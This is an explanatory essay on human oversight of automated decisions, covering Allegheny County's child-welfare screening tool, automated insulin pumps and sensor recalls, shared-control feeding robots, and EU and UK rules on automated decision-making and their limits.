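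Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the rest. Workers were just as likely to investigate a family that should have had the mandatory label even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

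De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as other families with the same displayed score, with a clear difference only at the top of the scale. The human check therefore gave more protection to children the machine had wrongly rated as safe than to parents it had wrongly rated as dangerous.

Workers could still hear the allegation and open the correct records, so they may have reached their own view of each family without noticing that the score didn't match the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues judge errors against the score the tool should have shown, which is only a prediction of removal. The study shows that workers didn't follow the score blindly, but it can't show how many of their decisions were right for the child.

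### Racial gaps with and without workers

More than half of the reports to the county's child-protection office involve a Black child, although Black people make up 13.5% of the population. Cheng and colleagues compared what workers actually did from 2016 to 2018 with what would have happened if decisions had been based on the tool alone, with every family scoring at least 15 investigated.

The county later found errors in how its data identified individual children and sent a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations with it:

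| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The original paper had put the gap at 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for workers using it, so the main result held. But the finding about accuracy changed. The tool had seemed more accurate than the workers (51.0% versus 46.5%), but with the new data it was less accurate (48.4% versus 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better.

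Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021 to learn how workers had narrowed the gap. Most said the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies. One screener complained that a family could get a high score from an anonymous report repeating an allegation the county had just investigated and dismissed. Others thought the tool missed how serious the current call was. One planned to override a low-risk recommendation because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's mental-health medicine and someone had made a similar report before.

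Several workers said they ignored race, but five screeners said they considered how racial bias might affect who gets reported. One of the five described a white teenager who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had failed to report the family. Discounting a family's contact with public agencies would narrow the racial gap even if a worker never thought about race, because Black families in the county have more of that contact on average.

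A narrower gap is weak evidence of good judgment on its own. If workers had followed the tool in half of all cases and tossed a coin in the rest, the gap would have fallen to

0.5 × 17.9 ≈ 9 points.

In interviews, workers gave sensible reasons for departing from the score, so their disagreement with it is unlikely to have been random. But the researchers had shown them figures on the racial gap before asking for explanations, and by 2021 the workers were using a newer version of the tool than the one the figures were based on.

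The comparison also depends on a policy that the county never adopted. Workers had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off Cheng and colleagues tried, from 10 to 20, but the tool's gap was among its largest at 15. Equal rates of investigation also aren't necessarily fair. If children in one group face more danger, investigating both groups at the same rate would leave some of those children unprotected.

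### The county's evaluations

The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), they counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, and a dismissal as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, decisions to investigate became more accurate, while dismissals may have become slightly less accurate. The racial gap in investigations narrowed, but the racial gap in accuracy may have widened.

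*Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the county's summary of a second Stanford evaluation, reports more favourable results. After introducing the tool, the county investigated more high-risk and fewer low-risk families, and removals within six months fell. The county also reported that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared, but neither change was statistically significant. The later period, October 2019 to March 2021, included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the county had also changed other policies. The tool doesn't affect abuse reports, so they help to separate its effects from those of the pandemic and the other policies. Removals after abuse reports also fell, but by less, and the fall was not statistically significant.

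Rittenhouse and colleagues studied reports made before October 2019 to avoid the pandemic. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Most of the effect came from families with scores of 18 to 20, for whom investigation is the default. Among them, the gap fell by 6 points, or 65%. The default raised investigation rates in this group, so the gap probably narrowed because the county investigated more white families rather than fewer Black families.

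This result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that workers reduced the tool's racial gap, because the two studies make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the tool deciding alone, which would have produced a much larger gap. The other study compared workers with and without the tool, and the gap was somewhat smaller with it.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimate that the tool cut the racial gap in removals within three months by about half. When they used abuse reports as a comparison group, this result was significant only at the 10% level. In an earlier version of the study, the estimated reduction was 73%, a figure the county included in its summary. The county called that version independent, although two of its authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, had been on the team that won the contract to develop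 the tool. An outside team should repeat the analysis, though this overlap doesn't make the results wrong.

### Poverty and disability data

The first version of the tool used records of welfare benefits and public mental-health treatment, but a parent who saw a private therapist left no such record. Critics, including Marissa Gerchick and colleagues in a 2023 analysis, argue that data like these measure poverty as much as danger. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the tool's creators say such data can be justified because they improve predictions, while Gerchick and colleagues reply that this is a choice about values that others might reasonably reject.

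The county answered that receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, compared with similar families without benefits. For the other 55%, benefits raised the score or made no difference. In late 2018 the county stopped using welfare benefits as an input, which removed the most direct link to poverty. But a supervisor pointed out to Cheng and colleagues that other records, such as those on mental health or crime, could still raise poor families' scores.

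The same problem is more acute with disability. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that US Justice Department lawyers were examining whether the tool discriminated against disabled people. The county told the AP that it had used disability-related data because they helped to predict removal, and that it had dropped some of them in updates. Predicting removal justifies using the data only if removal is a good measure of danger. If officials in the past removed children from disabled parents too readily, the model will predict the same decisions, and its accuracy will seem to support them. An independent ethics review found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods, but that argument has the same weakness.

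*The Number That Knocks*, a July 2026 article by the PMC Intelligence Desk in a newsletter critical of these tools, said that the federal inquiry had produced no public findings. It also described a $6 million federal programme to help child-welfare agencies pilot predictive tools. In late October, Allegheny County's website still described its tool as in use.

### Why workers could disagree

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to independent information was a key reason workers could resist wrong scores. The fault damaged the score's input data, but workers could still read the original records and had usually heard or read the allegation. If the screen had shown a neat summary of the tool's inputs, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and never opened the records.

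Workers also needed time to examine cases. Cheng and colleagues saw them discuss difficult ones across their cubicles, and supervisors could send someone to gather more facts before deciding. Nobody has measured how much time is enough, but a county that used the tool to cut staff would probably weaken this human check first.

Experience may be the hardest condition to preserve. Everyone on the hotline in 2016 had learned to judge reports without a score, but by 2026 many of them will have left. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of child-abuse hotline workers, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of colleagues who had worked before the tool arrived. New staff could practise on old cases with the scores hidden, but they would also need to learn how those cases turned out. Screeners don't normally find out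 how an investigation ended, so they can't tell which of their overrides were mistakes.

Finally, workers could override a low score more easily than a high one. A supervisor who dismissed a "mandatory" case had to document the reasons, while under the current rules investigating a low-risk family requires no special approval. A supervisor may also fear a child's death after a dismissal more than a complaint after a needless visit. These pressures could help explain why workers corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high, although De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't test this. The county could require a short written reason for either kind of override.

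The same freedom allows workers to ignore a correct score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports, from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that it relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. Allegheny's workers raised the same objections, which are often reasonable. But these objections fit nearly every case, so a worker can use them to dismiss a useful warning as easily as a wrong score.

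### What families can see and contest

Families have little part in the screening decision. The county can calculate a score before the parents know that anyone has reported them, and it doesn't ask them to check the records. If an investigator visits, the parents can dispute the allegation and explain their circumstances, but they can't learn the score from the investigator, who doesn't have it. Withholding the score protects parents from the prejudice it might create in the investigator, but it also keeps them from learning a possible reason for the visit.

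Parents who read the county's technical reports can learn what kinds of data the model uses, but not which records raised their own score. A mother might show that an old report concerned another woman with the same name, but she would have to know that it had counted against her. In 2023 the Associated Press reported on Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a Pittsburgh-area couple with disabilities whose baby daughter the county had placed in foster care. They did not know whether the tool had influenced the decision to investigate them.

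A court hearing gives parents a real chance to contest removal, because a judge has to consider the evidence. But the hearing comes after the investigation, and a family that the county investigates and then leaves alone may never have one. Once an investigation closes, the county could send parents the score and the main records behind it, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The investigator would still work without the score, and the records would be accurate if someone reported the family again. The county would also need to pay for someone independent to help parents who have trouble reading or are afraid of the agency.

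## Insulin pumps and feeding robots

An automated insulin pump and a feeding robot both act on the body of the person who uses them. Unlike the families in Allegheny County, that person knows about the machine, usually wants it and can often see what it is doing. In most of the earlier cases, people were safer when a human could overrule the machine. With these two devices, the human is sometimes too ill, tired or young to decide well, and giving the machine more control can help.

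### From a glucose reading to a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it by injection or pump. The amount they need changes with food, exercise, illness and sleep. If they take too little, their glucose rises and they can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. If they take too much, their glucose falls. A level below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) is hypoglycaemia, which can cause shaking, sweating and confusion. Hypoglycaemia is severe when the person needs someone else's help to recover. Most people aim to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the share of the day they spend there is called their time in range.

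An automated insulin system recalculates the dose every few minutes. A sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level and sends the reading to a control program on the pump or a phone. The program predicts the glucose level from recent readings and the insulin still active, then raises, lowers or stops the slow background flow of insulin. Some programs also add small extra doses. Safety limits cap how much the pump can deliver and stop the flow if the predicted glucose level is too low. If the readings stop arriving, the pump typically returns to a preset rate. The pump can't remove insulin from the body, so after too large a dose it can only stop delivery, and the user has to eat sugar.

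Meals are the hardest part, because food usually raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. Most commercial systems are therefore hybrids. They control the background flow of insulin but leave the meal dose to the user, who enters the amount of carbohydrate before eating. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026) points out that people often misjudge the amount or forget to enter it.

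Suppose a woman needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL. She enters 60 grams for a meal that contains 40, so she gets two units too many, enough to lower her glucose by an extra 100 mg/dL. If the pump's background flow is 0.8 units an hour, the pump would have to stop that flow for two and a half hours to make up for the mistake.

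### Trials in adults and children

Three randomised trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* tested the same hybrid program, Control-IQ, and together covered almost every age from two upwards (Sue Brown and colleagues, 2019; Marc Breton and colleagues, 2020; Paul Wadwa and colleagues, 2023). The comparison groups also wore glucose sensors but had no automatic control of this kind.

| Trial | Participants | Time in range, automated and comparison | Severe hypoglycaemia | Ketoacidosis |
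|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, six months | 168, aged 14 to 71 | 71% and 59% | None | One case, automated group |
| Breton, 16 weeks | 101, aged 6 to 13 | 67% and 55% | None | None |
| Wadwa, 13 weeks | 102, aged 2 to 5 | 69% and 56% | Two cases automated, one comparison | One case, automated group |

After adjustment for the groups' starting values, automation added 11 or 12 percentage points in each trial, or more than two and a half hours a day. The two severe cases among the youngest children don't suggest extra danger, because the automated group was twice as large as the comparison group. But trials of this size can't rule out a small difference in such rare events.

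Part of the benefit might have come from stopping insulin when glucose was about to fall, which older pumps could already do. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of randomised trials, describes a test of this with 38 children aged 2 to 14. Compared with a pump that only stopped insulin, full hybrid control added 6 percentage points of time in range for preschoolers and 14 for school-aged children. In another trial, 21 children spent 2% of their time below 70 mg/dL with automation and 7% without it while in hospital, or about half an hour a day compared with an hour and forty minutes.

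Adults who were already managing their diabetes well also benefited from automation. In *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*, 29 such adults spent 76.2% of their time in the target glucose range with automated insulin delivery, compared with 65.6% with their usual pump.

### Systems that need no meal entries

Fully automated systems also take over the meal dose. One of them, CamAPS HX, needs no carbohydrate counts or meal announcements. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis, mean age 68, used it for 20 days and their conventional insulin treatment for another 20. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% without it. The only severe hypoglycaemia in the automated period happened while the program wasn't running.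 A person who has stopped making daily insulin decisions may struggle to resume them when the machine fails, so a system like this needs a simple backup plan.

Teenagers often miss meal doses, so they may have the most to gain from systems that don't need meal entries. *Fully closed-loop systems* reports on 16 adolescents at a residential camp who used an open-source program in three ways for three days each: entering exact carbohydrate amounts, announcing meals roughly, and announcing nothing. Their average time in the target glucose range was between 80% and 83% with each method. The trial was too small and short to show that meal entries are unnecessary, and camp life is more regular than home life.

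Newer studies focus on meals the program has no warning of. Thabit, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Fully closed-loop control with ultra-rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, simulated missed meal doses to compare a faster insulin with a standard one. Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues (2026), in *The CRUMB study*, tested how automated systems responded when adolescents ate unannounced breakfasts, some mixed and some rich in carbohydrate. The insulin's speed matters because the program can respond only once glucose is rising. If the insulin acts slowly, much of it may still be working after the body has absorbed the meal, and glucose can fall too far.

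### When the sensor is wrong

All these systems depend on the sensor. Take a man whose true glucose is 110 mg/dL, exactly on target, but whose sensor shows 160. One unit of insulin lowers his glucose by 50. A program that corrects the whole difference will calculate

(160 − 110) / 50 = 1 unit,

and his glucose will fall to

110 − 50 = 60 mg/dL.

He is now below the safe limit of 70, although the program's arithmetic was correct. If a sensor reads *e* too high and the program corrects fully to a target *T*, true glucose ends up at *T* − *e*, whatever its starting level. With a target of 110, an error of up to 40 leaves him at 70 or above.

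Real systems give insulin in smaller steps and check glucose again every few minutes. This helps if the error is brief, but not if the sensor keeps reading 50 too high, because the program will bring the displayed value to 110 and the true value to 60. An automatic stop that acts when the display shows 70 has the same weakness, because the patient's true glucose is then 20 and he may already be unconscious. A cap on the dose slows the fall, but only a measurement from outside the system, such as a fingerprick test, can reveal the fault.

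Sensor error can also distort the trial results, because time in range is calculated from sensor readings. A program that kept a faulty sensor's readings in range would seem to work well even if the patient's actual glucose was out of range. HbA1c, a laboratory measure of average blood glucose over two or three months, provides a separate check. In the trial with 38 children, HbA1c fell from 7.4% to 6.9%, so the improvement there was probably real.

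Products on sale have made errors in this direction. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) reports that Abbott Diabetes Care recalled some of its sensors because they could give falsely high readings. The company knew of two injuries and no deaths at the time.

### Abbott's 2025 sensor correction

A year later Abbott had the opposite problem on a much larger scale. On 24 November 2025 it wrote to customers about FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that could show glucose lower than it really was. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, users who trusted these readings for long might eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay their insulin. The agency put the recall in its most serious class in February 2026.

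By 14 November 2025, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*. By 7 January 2026, reported injuries had risen to 860, with no further deaths reported. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* says the problem affected about 3 million sensors, and that about 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths occurred in the United States. These reports don't prove that a wrong reading caused each injury, and other injuries may have gone unreported.

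The FDA described the danger in terms of decisions people make themselves. Many users had no automated pump and chose every dose, but making the decisions themselves didn't protect them because they relied on the same wrong number an automated pump would have used. The pump would have made a similar mistake by cutting the insulin.

The FDA told patients to use a blood glucose meter when the sensor didn't match their symptoms or expectations. But Abbott designed the sensors to replace routine fingerprick tests, and high glucose can cause few obvious symptoms at first. The sensors are also for children as young as four, who may not be able to describe how they feel. A routine meter test soon after fitting each new sensor would catch some faults without relying on symptoms, though it would miss faults that developed later.

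### Sharing control of a robotic arm

Robotic arms help people with paralysis to eat, drink and pick things up. They are hard to control because an arm may have six or seven joints, while the user has only a joystick, a mouth-operated switch or voice commands. With a joystick, the user may have to switch between separate modes for moving the hand sideways, raising it, turning the wrist and closing the gripper. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes such controls as slow and tiring. It proposes shared autonomy, in which the user sets the goal and keeps final authority while software handles the fine movements.

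Some systems blend the two sets of commands continuously. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, used the rule

movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command,

where α runs from 0, for full manual control, to 1, for full automation. Suppose the software directs the arm straight ahead towards an apple, but the user pushes the joystick left towards a biscuit. At α = 0.5 the arm sets off diagonally, towards neither. At α = 1 the user can still stop this arm by releasing the joystick, but can't steer it. Final authority can therefore mean very different things depending on one setting.

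In other systems, the user and the robot take turns controlling the arm. The user might drive the arm close to a cup, then tap a screen to have the robot grasp it. This makes it clearer who is in control at each moment, but the handover can fail if the user leaves the arm in an awkward position.

### How much help people want

Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, studied ten people with spinal cord injuries who practised with a robot arm for an hour or two a week over three weeks. Some controlled the arm manually, and the others selected an object and let the robot fetch it. By the end, both groups took about the same time, and the automatic mode needed significantly less effort, but its users were not correspondingly more satisfied.

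*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010), which appears to be an earlier report on the same study, gives average scores of 2.19 for the manual group and 2.00 for the automatic group, on a scale from −3 to 3. This is no real evidence that people prefer manual control, because the gap is small, the groups were tiny and nobody tried both modes. The report also found that when the task took more commands, satisfaction fell sharply in the automatic group but hardly changed in the manual group, possibly because people forgive their own clumsiness more easily than a robot's.

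In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), ten people with limited mobility ate fruit from a robot's fork, and eight others watched videos of an actor doing so. In the low-autonomy mode, the user chose how the robot should pick up the fruit, when it should approach and at what angle it should offer the bite. In the other modes, the robot handled one of these steps, sometimes with a deliberate mistake. Participants showed no statistically significant preference between the levels of autonomy. They said they could accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time, but wanted fewer errors near the mouth.

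Even the low-autonomy robot planned and carried out its own movements, so the study provides little evidence about full manual control. One participant who owned an arm without automation said that getting a single piece of fruit to his mouth with it would take about 45 minutes, compared with an average of a minute and a half in the study. The researchers also ensured that the user's choices always succeeded, which probably favoured the low-autonomy mode. People with the most severe limitations gave higher ratings on the questions about autonomy. One of them wanted to give a single command and leave everything except its speed to the robot.

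*Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found similarly mixed results with harder tasks. Twelve people tried to get a drink and make popcorn, with and without automatic help. They opened a cabinet within five minutes in only 39% of attempts under manual control, compared with more than 90% under shared control. Shared control also lowered typical workload scores for the drinking task from about 40 to 23 out of 100. But only six people preferred it, while five preferred manual control and one liked both. Some wanted to beat the machine, and others found it too rigid.

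A sense of control may explain part of this. When Collier and colleagues raised α for 24 volunteers from the general public, the arm took shorter paths but people felt less responsible for its movements. The researchers caution that disabled users may experience control differently. Experience probably matters too. *SAPS* (2026) describes a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia and extensive practice operating robots. He found manual control much less work than other participants did, and preferred it to shared control.

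Since preferences differ this much, a fixed level of automation will suit some users badly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjusted the assistance themselves, and all settled on a level they liked.

### Ten meals at home

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025) describes a feeding robot that Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues built so that the user can pause it, send it back or take over its movements at any time. Two men with quadriplegia worked on the design as researchers, and one of them later used the robot at home for five days.

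He ate all ten of his planned meals with the robot, though the automation often needed help. The robot picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself in only five meals. In some lighting it couldn't find his face reliably, and he didn't want it near his eyes. He worked out a resting position from which one simple rotation brought the fork to his mouth, so he could do the last part with one button press. The engineers had not anticipated this. But he didn't want to control everything, and when they showed him how the robot mapped obstacles, he told them to automate that completely.

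In a separate test with six users, each bite typically took between one and two and a half minutes, compared with less than half a minute for people without disabilities. The users still tended to report more control and independence than when a caregiver fed them.

### Whether the user should always have the last word

The user of a feeding robot should nearly always be able to stop it, because a fork that stops short of the face does little harm. The robot can also stop itself, independently of the user. Nanavati's robot does so if it meets slight resistance near the face or if its safety monitor sends no signal for half a second.

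An insulin pump has no equally safe option, because stopping insulin for too long is also dangerous. Hypoglycaemia makes the problem worse by impairing the judgment the user needs to override the pump. A confused man who wakes at three in the morning with a glucose level of 45 mg/dL might see that the pump has stopped and order two more units. The extra insulin could kill him if the pump lets him make the final decision.

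However, a pump that refused extra insulin whenever the displayed glucose was low would endanger someone with one of the faulty Abbott sensors, because their true glucose might be 300. A better lock would open after a fingerprick test on a separate meter. The test would show whether the sensor was wrong, and a badly confused person probably couldn't get past the lock by accident.

Fatigue also weakens the claim, because each decision left to the user takes effort. Styler and colleagues first planned a single six-hour session, but the early participants became so tired that the team split it into two visits. One participant valued automatic help most on days when he wasn't feeling his best. Some people can barely signal an objection. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a robot whose user could veto its path with brain signals. Software read those signals correctly about 70%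 of the time. Suppose that 10 of 100 paths are unacceptable and the software is equally accurate for good and bad ones. It would register seven of the ten vetoes and also stop 27 acceptable paths.

Children of two or three can't manage insulin, so their parents make the final decisions, as a proxy did for some care-home residents. But parents sleep, and nursery staff may have little training, so the pump still has to act on its own for much of the day. A child can take over gradually, perhaps reporting symptoms at first, then entering meals, and later choosing settings with the clinic. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a useful middle step. Its participants, aged 13 to 19, had "Boost" and "Ease Off" buttons that made the program give more or less insulin without their having to calculate a dose.

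These cases suggest giving the user different powers in different situations.

| Situation | What the user can do | What the machine does if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fork near the mouth | Stop it, send it back or steer it | Stops short of the face |
| Glucose reads low | Stop insulin, but add more only after a meter test | Stops insulin, sounds an alarm and alerts a chosen contact |
| Glucose reads high | Add insulin up to an agreed limit | Gives limited corrections and sounds an alarm |
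| Sensor signal lost | Choose a dose after a meter test | Returns to the preset rate and sounds an alarm |

### The disability-rights reply

Disability-rights advocates have good reason to distrust arguments that begin with what a person can't do. Institutions and relatives have long used such arguments to take away decisions that disabled people could make themselves. The independent living movement, which grew in the United States from the 1970s, holds that independence means deciding what help to have and when, even if someone else provides it. The co-designer who died before he could test Nanavati's robot at home similarly said that with a robot, "it would be me feeding me". He had been so uncomfortable with other people feeding him that he sometimes didn't eat.

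On this view, a man's confusion at three in the morning is not evidence of poor judgment at noon. At noon he can decide what the pump should do at night, including when it should refuse his commands, and he can change his mind the next day. If the pump overrules him for a few minutes at night, it is following a rule he chose. Advocates also defend a right to take ordinary risks, since non-disabled people can eat too fast and choose unhealthy meals without anyone stopping them.

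People with diabetes can help design insulin systems as well as choose their settings. In 2015 Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and other volunteers released OpenAPS, a free design for an automated insulin system, because they were tired of waiting for manufacturers. Mercedes Burnside and colleagues (2022) tested an open-source system based on the OpenAPS method in a trial of 97 people aged 7 to 70. Participants using the system had glucose levels in the target range 71% of the time, compared with 55% in the comparison group. Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis.

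This is a strong argument against manufacturers fixing a pump's limits without consulting its users or explaining why. It doesn't show that every user should be able to remove every limit, since the people who build their own systems are unusually skilled and motivated. It also can't settle what to do for a toddler, who has never been able to choose a rule in advance.

Control over the machine also depends on other people's time. The man who ate ten meals at home needed someone to cut his food and set up the robot, and he thought it would be reasonable for busy caregivers to feed him themselves if this preparation took too long. Nine of the 12 people in Styler and colleagues' study said they would try the arm before asking a caregiver, but several doubted that it could help with dressing, bathing or other personal care. If an agency cut their care hours because they had the arm, they could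 lose control over those tasks even as they gained control over eating.

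## Legal duties of human oversight, and whether people can fulfil them

When a bank or welfare office uses a machine's score to judge someone, that person can't stop the machine the way a feeding robot's user can, and depends on the law for any say in the result. European law mostly protects these people by requiring another person to oversee the machine. That works only if the overseer can recognise a wrong output and is free to reject it.

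### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. In each case the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

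One way around Article 22 is to split the work, so that one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), considered this in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

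The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU ruled that, in those circumstances, calculating the score was itself an automated decision. Otherwise OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

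As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. If a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, the score determines the outcome, but a score that SCHUFA calculated in the same way may be only advice if the bank reads the applicants' files and refuses 60. The court set no threshold between the two. It also left the German court to determine whether German law validly authorised the scoring, so the ruling doesn't establish that SCHUFA broke the law.

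For vulnerable people, the more important part of the judgment may be that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition, which an organisation can violate even if the person affected never objects.

### The AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if a system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Nobody has to prove that the maker intended this. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges.

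This ban covers influence but not error. A program that wrongly stops a disabled tenant's benefit may do great harm, but it doesn't distort the tenant's behaviour. Slow harm will also be hard to prove. If a companion robot gradually displaces a widower's friends, his lawyer would have to show that the product changed his behaviour, that the harm was significant, and that bereavement at 50 counts as a "specific social situation".

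Errors come under the rules for high-risk systems, which include many of those used for benefits, credit and hiring. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, reject it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements resemble the conditions of ability and authority that researchers on automated vehicles proposed. However, even staff who are fully aware of automation bias can still be subject to it.

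The oversight duties will also apply later than planned. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review (2026), the law moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products. The postponement doesn't affect the ban on exploiting vulnerability.

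The AI Act's definition of an AI system leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people. Income averaging is such a rule, so a scheme like Robodebt could fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this gap, because it covers any automated processing of personal data.

### The British approach

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new text appears in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), where it was still marked as not generally in force in late January 2026. It generally permits solely automated decisions with safeguards, whereas EU law prohibits them with exceptions. The organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them comment, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result.

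The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation that uses such data needs either the person's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. A lender could refuse a loan automatically based on payment history, but a benefits office would need more justification to automate a decision based on disability records.

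The British text defines a solely automated decision more clearly, as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, so the definition might cover a bank that routinely follows a score. But a minister may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful. If a quick signature counted under those regulations, people would lose the safeguards even though organisations treated them as before.

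### Green's two objections

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that staff keep discretion to override the algorithm. The other seven require "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

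Green's main objection is that people can't do what these policies require. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms, but typically to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. Green also sees a basic contradiction when agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then rely on the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

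That last argument overlooks that an overseer doesn't have to predict better than the algorithm in general. A caseworker who learns by telephone that a client lost her job last week can correct an algorithm that is usually more accurate than he is. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many errors, and they had information missing from the score.

He also objects that oversight makes bad algorithms seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. It then upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is only reason to use scores if they may change a sentence, and in that case the court needed to ask whether they were good enough.

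Counting overrides doesn't solve the problem. Some official guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, so a manager might tell staff to disagree more often. Suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and staff reverse 50 decisions at random. On average, they will correct 2.5 errors and create 47.5 new ones, leaving

50 − 2.5 + 47.5 = 95 errors.

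### Experiments with human overseers

Recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI. With no AI, or an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one racial group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers, who may have cared less about the outcome than real recruiters would.

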